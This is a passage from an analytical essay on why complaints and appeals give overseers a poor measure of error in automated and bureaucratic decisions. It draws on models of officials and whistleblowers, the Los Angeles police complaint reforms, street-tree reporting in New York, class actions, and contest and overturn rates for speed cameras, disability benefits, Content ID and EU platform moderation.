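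Consider an official who believes that she ought to refuse. If she refuses, she is wrong with probability 1 − *q*, and the applicant will then complain. If she gives way, she is wrong with the higher probability *q*, but nobody complains, and her superiors will discover the mistake only if they happen to check. Let *r*<sub>c</sub> be the chance that they investigate a complaint, and *r*<sub>n</sub> the chance that they check a benefit nobody complained about. She will refuse honestly only if

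(1 − *q*) × *r*<sub>c</sub> ≤ *q* × *r*<sub>n</sub>.

Suppose the official is right 60% of the time, and the cost of investigating rises with the square of its probability (*r*²/2, in one of Prendergast's examples). If her superiors could count on her honesty, they would do best to investigate every complaint and 40% of the benefits granted. But then she would face a 40% risk of a penalty for refusing a benefit honestly and only a 24% risk for granting it against her judgment, so she grants it. To keep her careful and honest, they do best to investigate only 79% of complaints and 53% of benefits granted. In every 100 cases, they now carry out about 42 investigations instead of 40 and correct about 26 mistakes instead of 28.

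An agency that ignores some valid complaints may therefore be doing as well as it can. It ignores more of them when its officials are less competent, because an official who is often wrong has more to fear from a complaint. If an official were right 90% of the time, her superiors would need to ignore only about one complaint in a hundred. Prendergast uses the same reasoning to explain why bureaucracies are slow, because an official who waits for more information is surer of her decision and less afraid of a complaint.

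The model leaves out people who complain without a good case, and an agency that receives many such complaints has a more ordinary reason to ignore some of them. The model also depends on officials fearing for their jobs, and software has no such fear. But a manager sets the confidence threshold for issuing a penalty, and she may well fear complaints. She can reduce them by setting the threshold so high that many speeding drivers go unpenalized, since those drivers have no reason to complain to Congress.

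### What happened in Los Angeles

In the working paper *Drive and Wave*, Prendergast (2021) looks for this behaviour in the Los Angeles Police Department. The title is a phrase used in the department for cruising down the street in a patrol car instead of dealing with trouble.

In 1998, after the Rampart scandal, in which crimes by members of an anti-gang squad became public, the department began to investigate every complaint against an officer. Complaints rose from 2,712 in 1997 to 6,965 in 1998 and 9,244 in 2000. The department removed an average of 13 officers a year for misconduct between 1992 and 1997, and dismissed 60 in 1998. Even a baseless complaint could hurt an officer, because the department would not promote or transfer him while the case was open, and many cases took more than a year.

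The investigators could not keep up. In November 2002 the department let commanding officers dismiss complaints they considered frivolous, and it did not publicise the change. Complaints stayed above 5,000 a year, but the number the department upheld fell from 5,105 in 2002 to 1,899 in 2005.

Arrests per recorded crime fell by 40% after the first change and returned to their 1998 level by 2006. In those years, the rate barely changed at the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department, which polices neighbouring areas and did not change its complaint rules. Nine of the sheriff's stations are surrounded by areas that the city's police patrol, and the rate there was fairly steady too. After 2002, city officers also used force more often and stopped many more people in the street.

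Prendergast's explanation is that suspects, unlike crime victims, could now seriously harm an officer by complaining. A suspect knows if an officer has hit him, but a burglary victim usually can't tell whether an officer looked hard for the burglar, since the police solve few burglaries anyway. In the first quarter of 2005, the department upheld 71 complaints of neglected duty, and only 9 of them concerned a failure to investigate properly. One remedy Prendergast suggests is to check unsolved cases at random.

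His figures also fit the prediction that an agency will learn to ignore complaints. In the last quarters of 2006, 2007 and 2008, the department upheld 41 of 2,095 complaints about discrimination, racial profiling, unauthorised force and discourtesy. It upheld none of those about discrimination or profiling. The figures don't show how many of the rejected complaints were valid.

The study has several weaknesses. The arrest figures begin only in 1997, and the 1998 rules followed a scandal that might have changed how officers and the public behaved. Prendergast replies that the large fall in arrests came only in 2000, and that the public didn't know about the change in 2002. The size of the effect is also uncertain. When he compares individual stations on most serious crimes, the fall is about 26% if he counts each station's figure for each crime equally, and 12% if he gives more weight to common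 crimes. His theory suggests that arrests for drug offences, which have no victim to complain about a lazy officer, should have fallen further than others, but they fell only slightly further.

The study does not show how many of the missing arrests would have been proper ones. Some fall in arrests is desirable when a department stops its officers from abusing suspects. Killings rose by 49% in the city between 1998 and 2002 but did not rise in the sheriff's areas. This suggests that the police had also withdrawn from useful work, though the two areas had been on different trends before 1998. Prendergast declines to call the reform inefficient, because people disagree about how to weigh harm by the police against harm by criminals. The study is good evidence that officials change their behaviour when complaints start to matter, but weaker evidence that the change was for the worse.

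### Too many true alarms

A higher court may ignore a whistleblower who never raises a false alarm if she raises alarms too often. *Whistleblowing and Compliance in the Judicial Hierarchy*, by Beim, Hirsch and Kastellec, models a lower court that may depart from what a higher court wants, and a whistleblower, such as a dissenting judge, who can alert the higher court at some burden to herself. The higher court learns the facts only if it reviews the case, which takes time it could spend on other cases. The whistleblower knows that a review will reveal the facts, so she never raises an alarm about a ruling that the higher court would uphold. Every alarm therefore identifies a real error, but the higher court cannot tell from the alarm how serious the error is.

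Suppose the higher court values correcting a grave error at 100 and a slight error at 10, and a review takes time and effort equivalent to 40. If the whistleblower reports only grave errors, the court reviews every case she reports. If she also reports slight errors, and there are three of these for every grave one, a review is worth only 32.5 on average. That is less than the effort it takes, so the court stops reviewing her reports, and the lower court can commit grave errors safely. In the full model, the effort a review takes varies and the court's response weakens gradually, but the result is similar. A whistleblower who is more willing to report makes the lower court more obedient up to a point, and less obedient after that.

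In the model, even a whistleblower with exactly the higher court's preferences and costs raises the alarm too often. She considers whether each case deserves a review but ignores that frequent alarms make every alarm less credible.

An alarm should carry more weight when it comes from someone who seldom has reason to raise it. LSE's *Judicial dissents from ideological allies in lower court cases are more likely* (2015) describes evidence for this from American federal appeals courts, where three judges usually decide a case and the full court may rehear it. Dissents by judges ideologically allied with the majority were an important predictor of a rehearing. By the same reasoning, an overseer should take a complaint about a speed camera more seriously from a road-safety charity than from a motorists' club that has opposed every camera in the state.

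Beim and colleagues compare their result with a 2011 model by Takáts of banks that must report suspicious transactions. In that model, intermediate fines curb money laundering best. If the fine for failing to report is trivial, a bank has little reason to report anything, but if it is enormous, the bank will report whatever might conceivably look bad later. Suppose 10 of a bank's transactions are criminal and investigators have time to examine 100 reports. If the bank sends its 100 most suspicious transactions and 8 are criminal, investigators find all 8. If it sends 10,000 reports that include all 10 crimes, and investigators pick 100 at random, they will probably find none. Software that writes complaints for almost nothing could swamp an overseer in the same way.

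### Claims that anyone can check

Cameron and Gordon's model centres on verification. Voters judge an incumbent who must choose between two policies, one of which suits the circumstances. A skilled incumbent always knows which policy that is, while an unskilled one is right with probability *q*, greater than one half. Voters see neither her choice nor its result, but a sentinel may find evidence of whether she was right.

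If voters cannot check what a sentinel says, they can rely only on one they know to be neutral, and such sentinels are hard to find in politics. A rival candidate would accuse the incumbent of a mistake whatever he had found, so voters learn nothing from the accusation. An activist group would praise its favourite policy whether or not it had worked, so voters should ignore the praise too.

If voters can easily check the evidence, the rival will publish every mistake he can prove and keep quiet about the incumbent's successes. Voters who understand this can also learn from his silence, because he would have published proof of a mistake if he had it. If the incumbent can publish proof of her successes too, all the available evidence comes out, much as it should in a trial with a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. An activist group is less helpful than a rival even when the evidence is easy to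 check, because an incumbent who adopts the group's favourite policy can count on it to hide the policy's failures.

Evidence that voters can check has a drawback too. If mistakes are easier to prove under one policy than under the other, an unskilled incumbent may avoid that policy even when she thinks it is right. When a rival is watching, she does so if (1 − *q*) × π<sub>1</sub> is greater than *q* × π<sub>0</sub>, where *q* is the chance that she is right, π<sub>1</sub> is the chance that the rival obtains proof under the riskier policy, and π<sub>0</sub> is the chance under the safer one. This condition has the same form as Prendergast's, and it gives politicians, like police officers, a reason to prefer mistakes that are harder to prove. If she is right 60% of the time, she will avoid the riskier policy even when she believes it is right, provided that proof is more than 1.5 times as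 likely under it as under the safer one.

Easy verification would still remove most of the difficulties with complaints about penalties. A driver gains little from a lie that a clerk can expose in a minute. Beim and colleagues' problem of frequent alarms would largely disappear, because a court that could review cases without effort would review every one. If a clerk needs a minute to see that the car in the photograph is not the driver's, she can settle 12,000 complaints in 200 hours. If each driver says that the camera overstated his speed by three miles an hour, and testing the claim takes an hour, 12,000 complaints will occupy six people for a year, and an overseer with a smaller staff will have to choose which ones to ignore.

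### One pile of complaints, two error rates

Even if the overseer investigates every complaint and always decides correctly whether it is valid, she cannot tell from the complaints how often the agency is wrong.

The invented agency from the earlier sections issues 10 million penalties a year. We assume that 0.1% of the people it rightly penalises complain anyway. The table compares two versions of the agency, one making ten times as many mistakes as the other.

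| | Error rate of 2% | Error rate of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong penalties | 200,000 | 20,000 |
| Share of victims who complain | 1% | 10% |
| Valid complaints | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Unfounded complaints | 9,800 | 9,980 |
| All complaints | 11,800 | 11,980 |

The worse agency receives slightly fewer complaints. In both versions, people contest about 0.12% of all penalties, and the overseer cancels about 17% of those. An overseer who judged quality by either the contest rate or the overturn rate would think the two agencies were equally good. Yet the victims who stay silent lose $11.9 million a year in one version and $1.1 million in the other.

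The number of valid complaints depends on the error rate multiplied by the share of victims who complain, and the overseer sees only the product. If she knew that between 1% and 10% of victims complain, she could infer that the error rate is between 0.2% and 2%, but she cannot learn that share from the complaints themselves.

For the same reason, a change in the number of complaints is hard to interpret. In Los Angeles, complaints more than doubled in the year the department began to investigate all of them, which does not by itself show that misconduct rose as much. An agency that halves its errors may receive as many valid complaints as before if it also makes complaining easier, and an agency may appear to have improved because it made its complaint form harder to find.

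Silence is useful evidence that a penalty was correct only when most wrongly penalized drivers complain. If 2% of penalties are wrong and 1% of wrongly penalized drivers complain, a complaint raises the chance that a penalty is wrong from 2% to about 17%, which is a good reason to look at the case. Silence lowers that chance only to 1.98%. If 90% of wrongly penalized drivers complained, silence would lower it to about 0.2%, and the overseer could reasonably leave most uncontested penalties alone.

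Complaints do give her a minimum error rate. She has confirmed 2,000 wrong penalties, so the rate is at least 0.02%. If many of them came from the same camera, she also knows where to send an engineer. But she can't tell whether another 18,000 people paid a penalty they did not owe, or another 198,000.

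## Which of the people affected complain, and who complains for them?

An overseer who has confirmed 2,000 wrong penalties could estimate how many more there are if she knew what share of wrongly penalised people complain. That share varies from group to group, so if she relies on complaints, she may misjudge both how many people the agency harms and who they are.

### Naming, blaming and claiming

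*The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) divides the path from injury to complaint into three steps. In naming, a person recognises that she has been injured. In blaming, she holds somebody else responsible and believes that a remedy is possible. In claiming, she complains to whoever she holds responsible and asks for the remedy. For example, shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation used to take it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years. They named the injury when they came to see their condition as a problem, then blamed their employers or the manufacturers, and then claimed compensation.

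Most people drop out at the early steps, before any court or agency hears from them. Felstiner and colleagues think that naming may matter most, though it is hard to study because asking a worker about his symptoms can make him realise that he is ill.

Automation can interfere with each step. To name an injury, a driver must notice that her penalty is wrong. If the camera overstated her speed, she would have to remember how fast she was driving three weeks ago. Some automated decisions come with no notice at all, so the people affected may not know that a decision was made.

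People who blame themselves for a bad experience are less likely to see it as an injury or to complain about it. Felstiner and colleagues say people are more willing to complain if they think somebody hurt them on purpose. A camera has no motives, and a driver who reads that she was doing 38 miles an hour in a 30 zone may well conclude that she wasn't paying attention. If she does suspect a mistake, she may not know whether to blame the agency, the camera's manufacturer or the company that wrote the software.

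An automated system can also make replying dangerous. In 2013 Michigan introduced MiDAS, which looked for fraud in unemployment insurance. Over two years, with no human involved, it accused more than 40,000 people and demanded repayment with penalties of 400%. Gilman (2026) reports in *Code and Consequences* that an audit later found 93% of the accusations were wrong. The system did not distinguish fraud from innocent mistakes, and the design of its notices led people to admit to fraud by accident. Gilman adds that a hearing is essentially useless to someone who cannot find out how the software reached its decision.

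Reformers usually work on the last step, for example by waiving court fees or setting up small claims courts. Felstiner and colleagues suspect that this can increase inequality, because it helps only people who have already named an injury and blamed someone for it. A simpler appeal form would help a driver who is sure the camera was wrong, but not one who assumes she was speeding.

### When is a complaint worth making?

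A driver who has got as far as blaming the agency still has to decide whether to claim. If she considers only her own money, she should complain when

*p* × *S* > *c*,

where *p* is her chance of winning, *S* is the sum at stake and *c* is the cost of complaining, including her time.

Suppose she has a 50% chance of recovering her $60, and an appeal would take two hours of her time, which she values at $20 an hour. She can expect to gain $30 at a cost of $40, so she pays the penalty. If all 200,000 people whom the invented agency wrongly penalises are in her position, none complains, and the agency keeps $12 million it should not have.

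Small changes would alter her decision. An appeal would be worthwhile if it took less than an hour and a half, if her chance of winning were above two-thirds, or if the penalty were more than $80. The agency can also discourage her without making the appeal harder. If it accepts $30 from anyone who pays at once, she can pay $30 now or appeal and face a 50% chance of paying $60, which is also $30 on average. She would then have no financial reason to appeal, even if it took her no time.

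A driver's decision to appeal depends on how likely she thinks she is to win, and her estimate may be too low. *Rationing by Inconvenience*, a study of denied health insurance claims, found that patients who underestimated how often appeals succeed were less likely to appeal their own denials. A driver who has a 90% chance of winning but believes it is 50% gives up an appeal worth $54 to her.

If all 200,000 appealed, they would use time worth $8 million to recover $6 million in refunds, but their appeals could also prevent other wrongful penalties. Suppose that one appeal leads the agency to repair a camera that would have wrongly penalised another 50 people. The repair would save them $3,000, none of which would go to the driver who appealed. A complaint is partly a public good, like Downs's informed vote, so people make too few of them.

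### Do poorer people complain more?

The condition seems to imply that they should. A driver who values her time at $10 an hour would spend $20 worth of it on the appeal, less than the $30 she expects to gain, and $60 matters more to her than to a richer driver. But in a study of health insurance described by ScienceBlog, low-income patients had the highest rate of denied claims and were the least likely to contest them. Insurers are not officials, but a patient challenging one faces much the same task of understanding a letter and making a case to the organisation that sent it.

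One explanation is that *c* includes much more than time. Public administration scholars Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan use the term "administrative burdens" for the difficulties of dealing with the state, and divide them into learning, compliance and psychological costs. A driver has to find out that she can appeal and how, then fill in the form and collect her evidence. She may also dread arguing with an agency that has accused her of breaking the law. *Rationing by Inconvenience* cites such burdens, including the learning and psychological costs, as the reason patients never appealed many of their denials.

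Ignorance of the right to appeal may not be the main reason people don't complain. *Administrative Justice in Public Welfare Bureaucracies* (2021) draws on interviews with 28 American welfare recipients whom officials had sanctioned for violating work rules. Sanctioned recipients can ask for a hearing but rarely do. Nearly all of the 28 believed that the sanction was wrong and knew that they could appeal, so any who did not appeal had probably stopped only at the last step, making a claim. So few interviews cannot show how common this is, but they give reason to doubt that a line about appeal rights at the bottom of a notice will bring in most of the valid complaints.

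Some people are also better at handling bureaucracies. *Administrative capital and the reproduction of inequality* (2025), which uses a survey of Australian parents seeking support for children with disabilities, calls this ability administrative capital. It means knowing an agency's rules and processes, and how people behave in them, well enough to get a favourable result. An accountant who has corrected a tax assessment probably has more of it than a teenager with a first speeding fine.

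The evidence on who wins is less consistent. In the study that ScienceBlog describes, racial minority patients were generally less likely than white patients to contest a denial, but won more often when they did. *Rationing by Inconvenience* found that Black patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, were less likely to win their appeals. The two studies may have covered different patients and insurers. A group that finds it harder to appeal might also pursue only its strongest cases, which would raise its success rate even if insurers treated everyone's claims equally.

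### Fallen trees in New York

Researchers can count how many denied patients never appealed, because the insurer has a record of every denial. But a city has no list of the fallen trees that nobody reported, so a neighbourhood that sends in few reports may have few fallen trees, or its residents may not report them. Similarly, an overseer who receives few complaints about penalties can't tell whether few penalties were wrong or few of the people wrongly penalised complained.

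Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, found a way round it by using duplicate reports. The first report of a fallen tree shows that the tree is there. After that, how quickly other people report the same tree depends only on how readily people in the neighbourhood report things. If reports of a problem arrive independently and at a steady average rate, called λ, one can estimate the rate as

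λ = number of further reports ÷ total days of waiting for them.

The count for each problem starts just after the first report and ends no later than when the city inspects it.

Suppose two neighbourhoods each report 100 fallen trees, and the city inspects each tree ten days after the first report, which makes 1,000 days of waiting in each place. If the first neighbourhood sends 200 duplicate reports in that time, its reporting rate is 0.2 per tree per day, so a tree there lies for an average of five days before anybody reports it. If the second sends 50, its rate is 0.05 and the average wait is twenty days. The second neighbourhood therefore probably has more fallen trees that nobody has reported yet. Liu and colleagues prove that without duplicate reports it is impossible to separate the rate of reporting from the rate at which problems occur.

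They applied a fuller version of this method to 223,416 requests about New York's street trees, made between 2017 and 2020, adjusting for the kind of problem and the condition of the tree. Some neighbourhoods reported problems three times as quickly as others. The first report of a hazardous tree in poor condition took an estimated 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For a typical problem with roots, sewers or pavements, the estimates were 111 and 221 days. Areas with higher incomes, more graduates and more white residents tended to report faster. Chicago also had large differences between neighbourhoods, although some of the links with residents' characteristics differed.

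Simple counts of reports would have misled the city, because the neighbourhoods with the most reported problems per tree were, if anything, slightly slower to report them. Delays in reporting also added to differences in how fast the city responded. For the most dangerous problems, the median time from the problem arising to the city resolving it was about two days in Manhattan and fourteen in Queens.

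The method suits problems that several strangers can see, and Liu and colleagues warn that it does not easily handle private ones. A penalty notice is private because normally only one driver sees it. But a faulty camera harms many drivers, and an agency that finds one can use a similar method. Suppose one driver's complaint leads an engineer to discover that a camera has wrongly penalised 5,001 people, and the agency's files contain complaints from 50 of the other 5,000, or 1%. If the same share applied everywhere, 2,000 valid complaints would imply about 200,000 wrong penalties. That is probably an underestimate, since faults found through complaints are likely to be the ones drivers notice most easily.

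### One driver against a repeat player

A driver who does complain faces an opponent with far more practice. Galanter, in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, distinguishes "one-shotters", such as accident victims, who seldom go to court, from "repeat players", such as the insurance companies they face, who fight many similar cases and have little at stake in any one of them. The repeat player has specialists, knows the court's staff and often wrote the contract in dispute. It can also accept a loss in one case if that helps it in later ones.

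An enforcement agency that issues 10 million penalties a year is an extreme repeat player. Suppose a driver has a good argument that the law does not allow the agency to rely on its software's readings. If a court agreed, the agency could lose much of the $600 million it demands each year. It can avoid the ruling by refunding her $60, and she has little reason to refuse, since a ruling would earn her nothing more. Galanter expects repeat players to settle cases that might produce a bad rule for them and fight those that might produce a good one, so precedent comes to favour them over time. He cites figures showing that the US government took a tenth of its appealable defeats to the Supreme Court, while its opponents took nearly half of theirs. The government won about 70% of the appeals it brought.

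Selective settlement can mislead judges too. In 1995 Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, refused to let haemophiliacs who had caught HIV from blood products sue as a group. He thought their case was weak, partly because the manufacturers had won 12 of the 13 individual cases that had reached judgment. Klerman points out in *Posner and Class Actions* that the manufacturers had good reason to settle cases they expected to lose, so the 13 may have been the ones they expected to win. Lawyers for the patients told Klerman that a number of cases had settled. Similarly, an agency that refunds its worst mistakes before they reach a tribunal will have a low overturn rate there.

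Galanter presents his essay as conjecture, and *A Classic at 25* (1999) objects that nobody had yet shown that repeat playing matters in litigation, or even that the haves come out ahead. But an overseer still has a problem if the agency chooses which complaints go far enough to produce a ruling, even if the agency wins no more often than it should.

### Seventeen million borrowers

A class action lets one lawsuit stand for everyone with a similar claim. Posner gave the best-known argument for it in the Seventh Circuit's *Carnegie v. Household Intern., Inc.* (2004), a case about loans to people waiting for their tax refunds, often at annual interest rates above 100%. Lawyers for the borrowers said that the tax preparer had arranged the loans without revealing that the bank was paying it to do so. The bank and the tax preparer objected that a class of 17 million borrowers was too big to manage.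 Posner replied that without a class action there would be no lawsuits at all, because "only a lunatic or a fanatic sues for $30".

The remark describes the complaint condition when *S* is very small. A class action changes the result by letting a lawyer combine the claims. Suppose a lawyer can sue the invented agency on behalf of all 200,000 wrongly penalised drivers, with a 50% chance of recovering their $12 million. If the case costs her $1 million to bring and she keeps a quarter of whatever she recovers, her expected fee is $1.5 million, so she sues.

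The lawyer will not necessarily do what is best for the drivers. If the agency offers $4 million to settle before she has spent anything, she earns $1 million for certain, more than the $500,000 profit she could expect from fighting. Each driver gets $15 from the settlement, but could have expected $22.50 from the lawsuit. With so little at stake, no driver has a reason to supervise her. Klerman describes how a defendant can also negotiate with rival lawyers and settle with whichever of them accepts the least, and how Posner concluded that judges must protect the class. The Seventh Circuit did this for the tax borrowers. It overturned a judge's approval of an earlier $25 million settlement, about $1.47 per borrower, because it worried that the lawyers and the defendants had colluded.

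A class action also works only if the claims are alike. Drivers penalised by the same faulty camera can share one expert witness. If 200,000 drivers each have a different reason for being innocent, the court would have to hear each claim separately, and a lawyer probably wouldn't take the case.

### Sentinels who act for others

Other people and organisations complain on behalf of victims for their own reasons, and those reasons affect which errors an overseer hears about. The table gives typical patterns.

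| Sentinel | What it gains | Cases it tends to take | Cases it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal aid lawyers | Public funding | Serious losses among people poor enough to qualify | Small sums, and people just above the income limit |
| Class-action lawyers | A share of the money | Many similar losses | Losses that differ from person to person |
| Unions | Members | Problems that many members have | Problems of non-members |
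| Campaign groups | Progress for a cause, and donations | Cases that raise a principle | Dull technical errors |
| Journalists | An audience | Dramatic harm to a sympathetic person | Small, scattered losses |
| Legislators' caseworkers | Votes for the legislator | Constituents who write in | People who cannot vote or never write |
| Ombudsmen | A reputation for fairness | Persistent people whom the agency has turned down | People who gave up early |

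An ordinary lawyer may not help with a small claim. Felstiner and colleagues cite Stewart Macaulay's study of lawyers whom consumers had approached about defective goods. The lawyers typically persuaded the client that the grievance was not serious, had no remedy or wasn't worth pursuing. Some were reluctant to offend local businesses that might hire them later.

Legal aid is meant to fill this gap, but governments ration it. In Britain, someone who thinks a company's algorithm discriminates against her can in theory get legal aid to sue under the Equality Act, but Lawrence-Archer and Naik (2023) point out in *Does the law allow non data subjects to challenge algorithmic harms?* that the income limit is very low. A claimant who loses may also have to pay the other side's lawyers, which can cost tens or even hundreds of thousands of pounds. The complaint condition should include that risk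 too. If losing would cost the driver an extra $20, her expected gain from a 50% chance at $60 falls from $30 to $20. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which regulates discrimination, can help with legal costs, but Lawrence-Archer and Naik found that it listed only 14 occasions when it had done so.

Unions and campaign groups can turn one-shotters into something like a repeat player. A delivery drivers' union might collect 300 penalty notices from its members and notice that 40 came from the same camera, which no driver could have discovered alone. A campaign group may also refuse a refund that a single driver would accept. Galanter observes that organisations fighting over a principle are less willing to settle than those fighting over money. But their lawyers must still act for the individual client. A company's lawyer may advise it to drop a case that could set a bad precedent,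 but a driver's lawyer would breach professional ethics by pressing her to drop hers for the sake of other drivers.

Journalists can help people to name an injury and blame someone for it. Felstiner and colleagues recall a Chicago television programme about a woman who sued the police and won after they strip-searched her during a routine traffic stop. Hundreds of women telephoned the station with similar stories. An easier complaint form would not have prompted women who had been too ashamed to complain. In Michigan, journalists and lawyers eventually exposed MiDAS's faults, but Gilman says this took more than a decade of investigation and litigation. The journalists could also report bankruptcies and broken marriages, which a $60 penalty rarely causes.

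A legislator's caseworkers and an ombudsman charge nothing, which lowers *c*, but both mostly wait for people to come to them. A caseworker may stop once the agency cancels the constituent's penalty. An ombudsman is better placed to ask what caused the error and to recommend refunds for people who never complained, but will often require a driver to complain to the agency first. If the agency immediately refunds 1,900 of the 2,000 people with valid complaints, the ombudsman can hear from at most 100 of them and will probably miss the clearest mistakes.

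## How many automated decisions are ever contested?

The invented agency from the earlier sections had a contest rate of about 0.12%. Rates for real systems range from well under 1% to more than 30%, depending on what is at stake, who decides, and which stage of a challenge the publisher counts. Many publishers also report how often challenges succeed, and the two figures together put very wide limits on how often the decisions can be wrong.

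### Four systems

New York City has more than 2,200 speed cameras near schools. When one records a vehicle going more than ten miles an hour over the limit, a technician checks the images and the city sends the owner a $50 penalty. The city's *New York City Automated Speed Enforcement Program 2024 Report* (NYC DOT) gives the number of penalties issued, contested and overturned, but only up to 2023. Newer British figures are harder to combine because they cover different places. The Traffic Penalty Tribunal's *Annual Report 2025–26* (2026) counts appeals in Wales and in England outside London, but not the penalties issued there. *Over 9.4m PCNs now issued in London annually* (Moran, 2025) gives a penalty total, but only for London, where the tribunal has no jurisdiction.

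Personal Independence Payment (PIP) helps people in England and Wales with the extra costs of a disability. It provides a baseline for comparison with automated decisions because people make the decisions. A health professional usually assesses the claimant, and an official at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) then decides whether to pay.

Content ID, YouTube's software for finding copyrighted material, compares videos with reference files from copyright owners, who can block a matching video or take its advertising revenue. Owners chose the revenue in more than 90% of claims in 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*.

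The fourth system covers many companies. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users the right to challenge a platform that removes their posts, suspends their accounts or makes their content harder to find. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports how many decisions users have challenged through the platforms' own complaint systems.

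| System and period | Who decides | Decisions | Contest rate | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York speed cameras, 2023 | City officials, using camera images | 5.93 million | 2.8% | 14% of hearings |
| PIP, quarter to April 2026 | Government officials | About 414,000 | About 18% | 28% of first reviews, over five years |
| Content ID, 2025 | Copyright owners, using YouTube's software | 2.5 billion | 0.51% | 67% |
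| Platform moderation in the EU, first two years | Companies | No total given; users contested 165 million | Unknown | 30% |

The contest rate for PIP is an estimate. DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) records 74,000 requests for a first review in the quarter and about 414,000 completed claims, reviews and changes of circumstances, but some of the requests must concern decisions from an earlier quarter. The rate for the European platforms can't be estimated without the total number of decisions they made. If the rate were 1%, they would have made 16.5 billion decisions.

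The contest rates are comparable only as orders of magnitude, and the overturn rates are hardly comparable at all. New York's 14% is the share of hearings in which a judge found the owner not guilty, while Content ID's 67% is the share of disputes in which the copyright owner gave up or failed to reply. The rules also differ, since New York's officials apply a state law, whereas 99% of the platforms' decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced their own terms and conditions. A user can argue that a platform misapplied its own rule, but cannot appeal on the ground that the rule itself is bad.

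### Who hears the challenge?

New York City mails the owner a notice of the penalty with instructions for requesting a free hearing online, by mail or in person. The owner has 30 days before the city can add a $25 late fee. An administrative law judge decides the case and may consider hearsay and other evidence that an ordinary court would exclude. The judge is separate from the department that runs the cameras but works for the Department of Finance, which collects the fines.

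After getting a decision letter, a PIP claimant normally has a month to ask the DWP to reconsider the decision. If the DWP does not change it, she has another month to appeal to an independent tribunal. Both steps are free, but the median wait for the first was 79 days in January 2026, according to a ministerial answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Personal Independence Payment*.

On YouTube, the copyright owner who made a claim is the first to review a dispute over it. According to YouTube's transparency report for the second half of 2023, the uploader can dispute a claim for free, and the owner then has 30 days to release or reinstate it. If the owner reinstates it, the uploader can appeal, and the owner has seven days to release the claim or demand the video's removal under copyright law. The uploader can answer that demand with a formal counter notification, after which YouTube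 restores the video unless the owner shows within ten business days that he has gone to court. A court is normally the only independent reviewer. In 2025, 10,698 of 2.5 billion claims reached a counter notification, and fewer than 1% of those led to a lawsuit, so judges may have seen about a hundred.

European users formally have a better route. Platforms must explain every moderation decision and offer an internal complaint procedure, as heise online's *50 million times right* describes. The procedure is free, and users have at least six months to use it. They can then go to an independent dispute body, usually at little or no cost. Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, explains in its *Transparency Report* (2026) that platforms must engage with it in good faith but can decline to carry out its decisions.

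Unlike the others, the European system also lets people who report a post challenge the platform's refusal to remove it, so someone has a reason to object when the platform is too lenient. Courthouse News reports that the Appeals Centre reviewed more than 1,400 such refusals over alleged hate speech and disagreed with the platform in 70% of them.

### From 0.6% to 99.6%

Suppose people contest 1% of an agency's decisions and reviewers overturn 60% of those. Out of every 1,000 decisions, people contest ten, of which six turn out to be wrong and four right. Nobody has examined the other 990. If they are all right, the error rate is 0.6%, and if they are all wrong, it is 99.6%. With *c* for the contest rate and *o* for the overturn rate, the error rate lies somewhere between

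*c* × *o* and 1 − *c* × (1 − *o*).

The same reasoning puts the error rate of New York's cameras in 2023 between about 0.3% and 98%, and that of Content ID in 2025 between about 0.35% and 99.8%. The upper figures are implausible, but ruling them out requires an assumption beyond the statistics.

NYC DOT reports that 99.7% of the notices issued in 2023 "were found guilty either by plea or adjudication". The remaining 0.3% are the notices that judges dismissed, so the department must be treating every owner who did not contest a notice as having admitted it was right. It does not state this assumption, which is a very strong one because some of those owners surely paid the $50 to avoid dealing with the city again.

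A milder assumption is that wrongly penalised people are at least as likely to contest a decision as rightly penalised people. Errors are then at least as common among contested decisions as among uncontested ones, so the error rate can be no higher than the overturn rate. This shrinks the range in the first example to between 0.6% and 60%. For New York's cameras the range becomes 0.3% to 14%. For PIP it is roughly 5% to 28% counting only the first review, and successful appeals to the tribunal would raise both ends.

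To narrow the range further, one has to say how much likelier wrongly penalised people are to contest. If they are *k* times as likely as the others, contested decisions have *k* times the odds of being wrong that decisions in general have. So if *e* is the error rate,

*o*/(1 − *o*) = *k* × *e*/(1 − *e*).

For New York, a *k* of 2 gives an error rate of 7.3%. A *k* of 10 gives 1.5%, or about 91,000 wrong penalties in 2023, nearly five times as many as the judges dismissed. For Content ID, even a *k* of 100 gives an error rate of 2%, which would be about 50 million wrong claims a year, compared with fewer than 9 million disputes that uploaders won. Nobody has measured *k* for either system.

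### When a reversal is not an error

All these sums assume that a decision is wrong if and only if somebody overturns it. But many challenges succeed because the other side stops defending the decision.

The English and Welsh traffic tribunal allowed 7,152 appeals in 2025–26 and refused 10,029, so motorists won about 42% of them. But in 4,831 of the cases they won, the authority chose not to contest the appeal. If we exclude those cases and the 337 appeals that motorists withdrew, adjudicators decided for the motorist in 19% of the rest. For the Dartford river crossing, where cameras identify drivers who have not paid the toll, authorities did not contest 450 of the 467 appeals that motorists won.

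An authority may stop defending a penalty because it was plainly wrong. It may also stop because the motorist has only now sent proof that she had sold the car, in which case its original decision was reasonable given what it knew. Or it may stop out of sympathy, whereas adjudicators must apply the law as it stands and cannot consider mitigating circumstances. The 42% is therefore probably too high as a measure of how many contested penalties were legally wrong, and the 19% is probably too low because it leaves out the cases that were too weak for the authority to defend.

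PIP has the same problem. Between 2021 and 2025, the DWP changed its decision in the claimant's favour before the hearing in 19% of appeals against initial decisions, and in 45% of appeals against reviews of existing awards. On YouTube, a copyright owner with thousands of claims may let a dispute expire because replying would take more effort than the revenue is worth. If so, *c* × *o* is not a safe minimum for Content ID either, though an owner who doesn't think a claim is worth a reply may have had little reason to make it.

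### Do people with strong cases appeal more often?

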